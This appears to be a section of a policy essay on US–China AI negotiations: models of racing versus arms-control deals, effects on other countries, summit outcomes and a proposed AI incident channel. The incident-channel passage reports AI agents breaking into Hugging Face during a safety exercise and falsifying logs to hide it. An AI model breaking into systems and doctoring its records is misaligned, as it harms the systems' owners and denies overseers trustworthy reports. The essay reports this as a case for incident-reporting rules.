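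If devices enforce the rules automatically, a state that secretly found a flaw in them could unlock all its chips at once and race while its rivals were still bound by the rules. Under an agreement based only on verification, the others could respond as soon as they detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases, even though it prevents less.

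### Why a leader might refuse

A state that expects to win an AI race has to give up a lot to accept a balance of power. In Aarne and Petrie's model, suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The leader can expect 1.08 from racing, so it rejects an equal agreement worth 1. The laggard can expect only 0.27, so it would gladly offer the leader concessions worth 0.08 to accept parity.

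No such offer works if the leader values victory highly enough. If winning is worth 3 to both states, the leader expects 2.16 from a race and the laggard 0.54. Their combined 2.7 exceeds the 2 they would get from the agreement, so no division of its benefits could satisfy both. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise value for winning. They estimate that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and they acknowledge that the results are quite sensitive to this value.

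States would also have to agree on which balance to preserve. A leading state might accept a freeze that kept its advantage, much as the Washington Naval Treaty preserved the lead of the American and British fleets, but a lagging state might insist on equality. Aarne and Petrie describe the guarantees they propose as relatively radical and speculative, and think states would consider them only if convinced that AI was extremely dangerous.

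As an alternative, they suggest sovereignty guarantees, under which the leader would keep developing AI but promise not to threaten other states' independence. It might renounce technology that could undermine their nuclear deterrents, such as advanced missile defence, or train its military drones to refuse offensive missions. The leader would much prefer this, since it could keep most of the benefits of AI.

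Missile defence is easier to name in a treaty than a technology no one has foreseen. Rivals might have to monitor the leader's entire research system to be sure that it was not working on such a technology. Aarne and Petrie count drones that refuse to attack among their most speculative ideas. They also note that by the time a new danger appeared, the laggard might be too weak to insist on anything. It therefore has a reason to demand a balance of power early, while its army and economy still give it some leverage. However, if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive advances in AI, a laggard can safely accept the weaker guarantee.

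### Countries left out of the bargain

An agreement between the United States and China could make both safer while leaving other countries worse off. Stafford and Trager point out that their model measures only the welfare of the two competitors. If a deal delays useful technology, other countries may lose medicines and economic growth without compensation. If the technology is dangerous enough, they may prefer a complete ban to a deal that lets the leader continue developing it.

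Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without frontier AI are already vulnerable. When Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the selected users included no company or government outside the United States. The US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to add more users, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model.

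A two-month delay in access to frontier AI may not matter to a hospital, but it can matter in cyber defence or financial trading, where success depends on having better AI than the opponent. Leicht expects countries without such access to keep growing richer in absolute terms while losing influence over the states that have it. The argument depends on AI progress continuing and the gains going mainly to American developers. It would be much weaker if open models stayed close to the frontier, but Leicht thinks Chinese companies are beginning to abandon open models.

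Many of these governments want their own AI industries. Leicht warns that protecting a weaker domestic model from competition raises costs for every company that has to use it, and those companies then need protection too. In this view, middle powers should focus on securing access to the best systems and using them well. But the provider can easily withdraw access, so a country that follows this advice needs something to bargain with.

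The Netherlands and Taiwan could demand a place in any agreement that relied on controlling chips, because the great powers would need their cooperation. Countries without such leverage would have to depend on the great powers' generosity or on competition between them for support. China's proposal for an international AI organisation is partly a bid for that support. The great powers would have less reason to make such offers if they settled their rivalry.

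## What the great powers have agreed so far

The United States and China have held official talks on AI on and off since May 2024. What they have agreed to is evidence of how much they will give up. The results of such talks can improve communication, restrict how states use AI, limit its development, provide verification, or share the gains.

### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments would hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of these discussions modest.

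The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Beijing treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

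Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, says the Americans concentrated on safety and the Chinese on export controls (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026). He takes this as proof that Beijing was not negotiating in good faith. We would also expect a government that thinks it is behind to focus on export controls, because the chips it cannot buy matter more to its position than a shared view of accidents.

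In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and the Chinese summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. The two governments probably gave up little, because neither had said that it wanted a machine to make this decision. The understanding is also almost impossible to verify, since an inspector would have to examine the nuclear command system. It would still allow a president to order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

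According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. It could end without anyone breaking a promise. Jervis warned that leaders cannot bind their successors, and this applies even to an agreement to keep talking.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system. On the flight home he said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but did not name any. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold such talks because it was in the lead.

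The Chinese side was more definite. The state newspaper China Daily reported that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). An agency summary of the American fact sheet, published in Hindustan Times as *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers Boeing aircraft, beef and North Korea, but not AI.

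Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, and Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Both governments then published lists of what the presidents had agreed. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

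| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |
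| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks with Russia and China | Not mentioned |

The two texts contain the same government commitments on AI but use different terms for it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. When reporters asked about the new term, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American usage and that the parties could discuss the matter further, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. The difference could cause trouble in a later treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" could apply to every chatbot or only to systems that nobody has built.

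The Chinese text also promises that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

The September trade deal shows that the two governments find it easier to agree on goods with no military value. They plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, limited to goods they call non-sensitive, such as fish, cosmetics, toys and small appliances. The equal sums also keep either government from claiming that the other got more. AI can add to military power, and an agreement on it would leave each side able to claim that the other had gained more. On 26 September, the day the Chinese list came out, Trump said he did not want to integrate American AI development with China's, because the United States wished to keep its advantage.

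### How an incident channel could work

Each government would use the channel to warn the other about serious incidents involving its AI. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

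VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes several analysts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country on its own. In one recent example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both presidents should be told quickly if an incident involves nuclear command systems.

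The channel would mainly help countries tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a hospital network fails in country A, and A considers an accident and an attack by B equally likely. B reports 80 per cent of its accidents, and falsely reports an accident after 30 per cent of its attacks. A should then lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to about 27 per cent if it receives a report, and raise it to about 78 per cent if it doesn't.

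Once a channel exists, then, A has reason to be suspicious when B stays silent. This is dangerous if B's government is silent only because a company has not told it what happened. Suppose B hears about only half as many accidents and so can report 40 per cent of them. A report then lowers A's estimate to 43 per cent and silence raises it to 54 per cent, so A learns little either way. Triolo argues that both countries first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the example shows why. Even a company that wants to comply may be slow to notice an incident if its agents falsify the logs.

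A government that sends an alert admitting one of its models has escaped control also reveals roughly what that model can do, which is useful to its rival's spies. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in inspections, though a government can choose what to put in an alert.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

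The third summit took place on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. The result that attracted most attention was an agreement on military AI, which the public knows of mainly from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), attributes the agreement to him throughout. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

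In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military AI. Xi's statement is compatible with what Bessent said but much broader, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view, not as something both presidents had agreed. We can be fairly confident that the presidents discussed the subject, but much less confident that Beijing considers itself bound by Bessent's version.

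Bessent's version is also unclear. He said in one sentence that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and in another that no major military operation should be launched without a human. The first rule would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, but the second would allow it if an officer had ordered the attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

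The most important part of the rule may be how much human participation counts as enough. The American system used in Iran helped planners select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One officer checking them all without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each, yet a human would still have been involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He fears that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will accept whatever the machine recommends. The United States is moving in the same direction. In September its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

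Trump also spoke of guardrails for AI in general. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both thought some safety measures, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz) reports that when asked what these would involve, he said they had not discussed definitions. Back in Washington the next day, he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation unless it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump named no guardrails, and the word does not appear in the Chinese account, so the presidents agreed at most that there should be some.

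The only new agreement in the Chinese account is to map out an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The account doesn't specify the plan's contents or a deadline. Both governments have used the phrase since the spring to describe the whole relationship, including trade, and it has little to do with strategic stability as arms controllers define it. The plan could cover AI and nuclear weapons, or only issues such as soybean trade and student visas.

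### Who runs the talks now

Bessent and He were due to lead the next round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. This section covers results up to the week before that date, so it does not include anything settled there. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent and He have far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, and they prepare the AI talks through the same channels as the tariff talks. This could solve the problem of 2024, when the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls with Americans who had come to discuss safety. Bessent's department helped write the chip rule that came into force on the day of the Shenzhen summit, so he could in principle trade looser controls for restraint, but he has shown no sign of wanting to. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing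 to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead".

Tying AI to trade also carries a risk. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, the people who would have to keep the AI channel open will also be fighting over tariffs.

### Wider agreements

Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would stifle it. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had said at the same meeting that the lack of global governance was an enormous risk. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports both remarks. Trump's position rules out a world regulator but not necessarily a deal with one rival, the kind of deal he seems to prefer.

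China is friendlier to international institutions, but neither the September list nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen proposes slower AI development. Xi said in Washington that the two countries should both develop AI well and manage it well. A country trying to catch up would have good reason to reject a slowdown that froze its rival's lead, much as the Soviet Union might have rejected a missile freeze in 1964 even if it had not required inspections.

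In July 2025, a few days after Washington published its plan for dominance in AI, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. He called for a global framework based on broad consensus and warned that monopolies and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises" (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). Poorer countries could gain a good deal if the organisation provided them with models and training. It would also give China a forum in which many members share its dislike of American export controls. China can create the organisation without American consent, so the proposal is not a bargain between the two powers.

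Russia has played only a minor part in AI diplomacy. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Putin said afterwards that all three broadly agreed on the need to watch certain uses of AI to prevent security threats. He announced no commitment, and Russia belongs to neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

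At the United Nations, the United States and China have readily supported non-binding texts. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Neither resolution covers military AI. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance to inform governments, but neither has the power to restrain them.

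### Which kinds of agreement are missing

| Result | Category | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Communication | Lapsed |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Rule of use | Confirmed by both governments, with no means of checking |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Communication | Second round due on 27 November |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Communication | Agreed, but with no published threshold or staff |
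| Military crisis memorandum, 2026 | Communication | Promised |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Rule of use | Announced by Bessent, with no written text |
| "Joint guardrails", 2026 | Unclear | No definition |
| Action plan, 2026 | Unclear | No published contents |

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI development, any verification or any sharing of the gains. Nothing in the table requires either country to train smaller models, buy fewer chips or admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Comparing testing methods could eventually help with verification, because a treaty that limited what models can do would need tests that both sides trusted. But a government can explain how it tests its models without showing anyone the results. American sales of H200 chips give China some access to the technology, but these are commercial sales under licences that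 Washington can refuse.

The rules of use have become broader but weaker. The 2024 understanding, which both governments put in writing, covered only nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers every kind of major military action, but it is based on a television interview.

### First steps, or the most that rivalry allows?

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues for the more hopeful reading in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), writing that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a channel for incidents. The governments have since agreed to set up the channel, and Bessent expects the exchanges on testing to happen. Starting with narrow steps is sensible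 in a trust dilemma, because each promise a state keeps makes its rival a little more confident that it will keep the next one.

McGuire doubts that many more steps will follow. He said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the models in which a fairly close race is the hardest to stop. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence.

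The agreements cannot settle the question, because a state in either game would benefit from them. Even a government determined to race would want a hotline and would not want a computer to start a nuclear war. The Cold War does not settle it either. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, before they agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, but the Soviet Union built most of its long-range missiles between the two agreements.

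A step that put either government at some disadvantage would support the hopeful reading. A written military rule with definitions would restrict two armed forces that are trying to speed up their decisions. A prompt alert about an embarrassing accident would be stronger evidence, because the government that sent it would be giving its rival real information about its AI. After the Lima understanding in 2024, little more followed for well over a year, as AFP noted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. If the new channel still has no staff or threshold a year from now, that will support McGuire's view.
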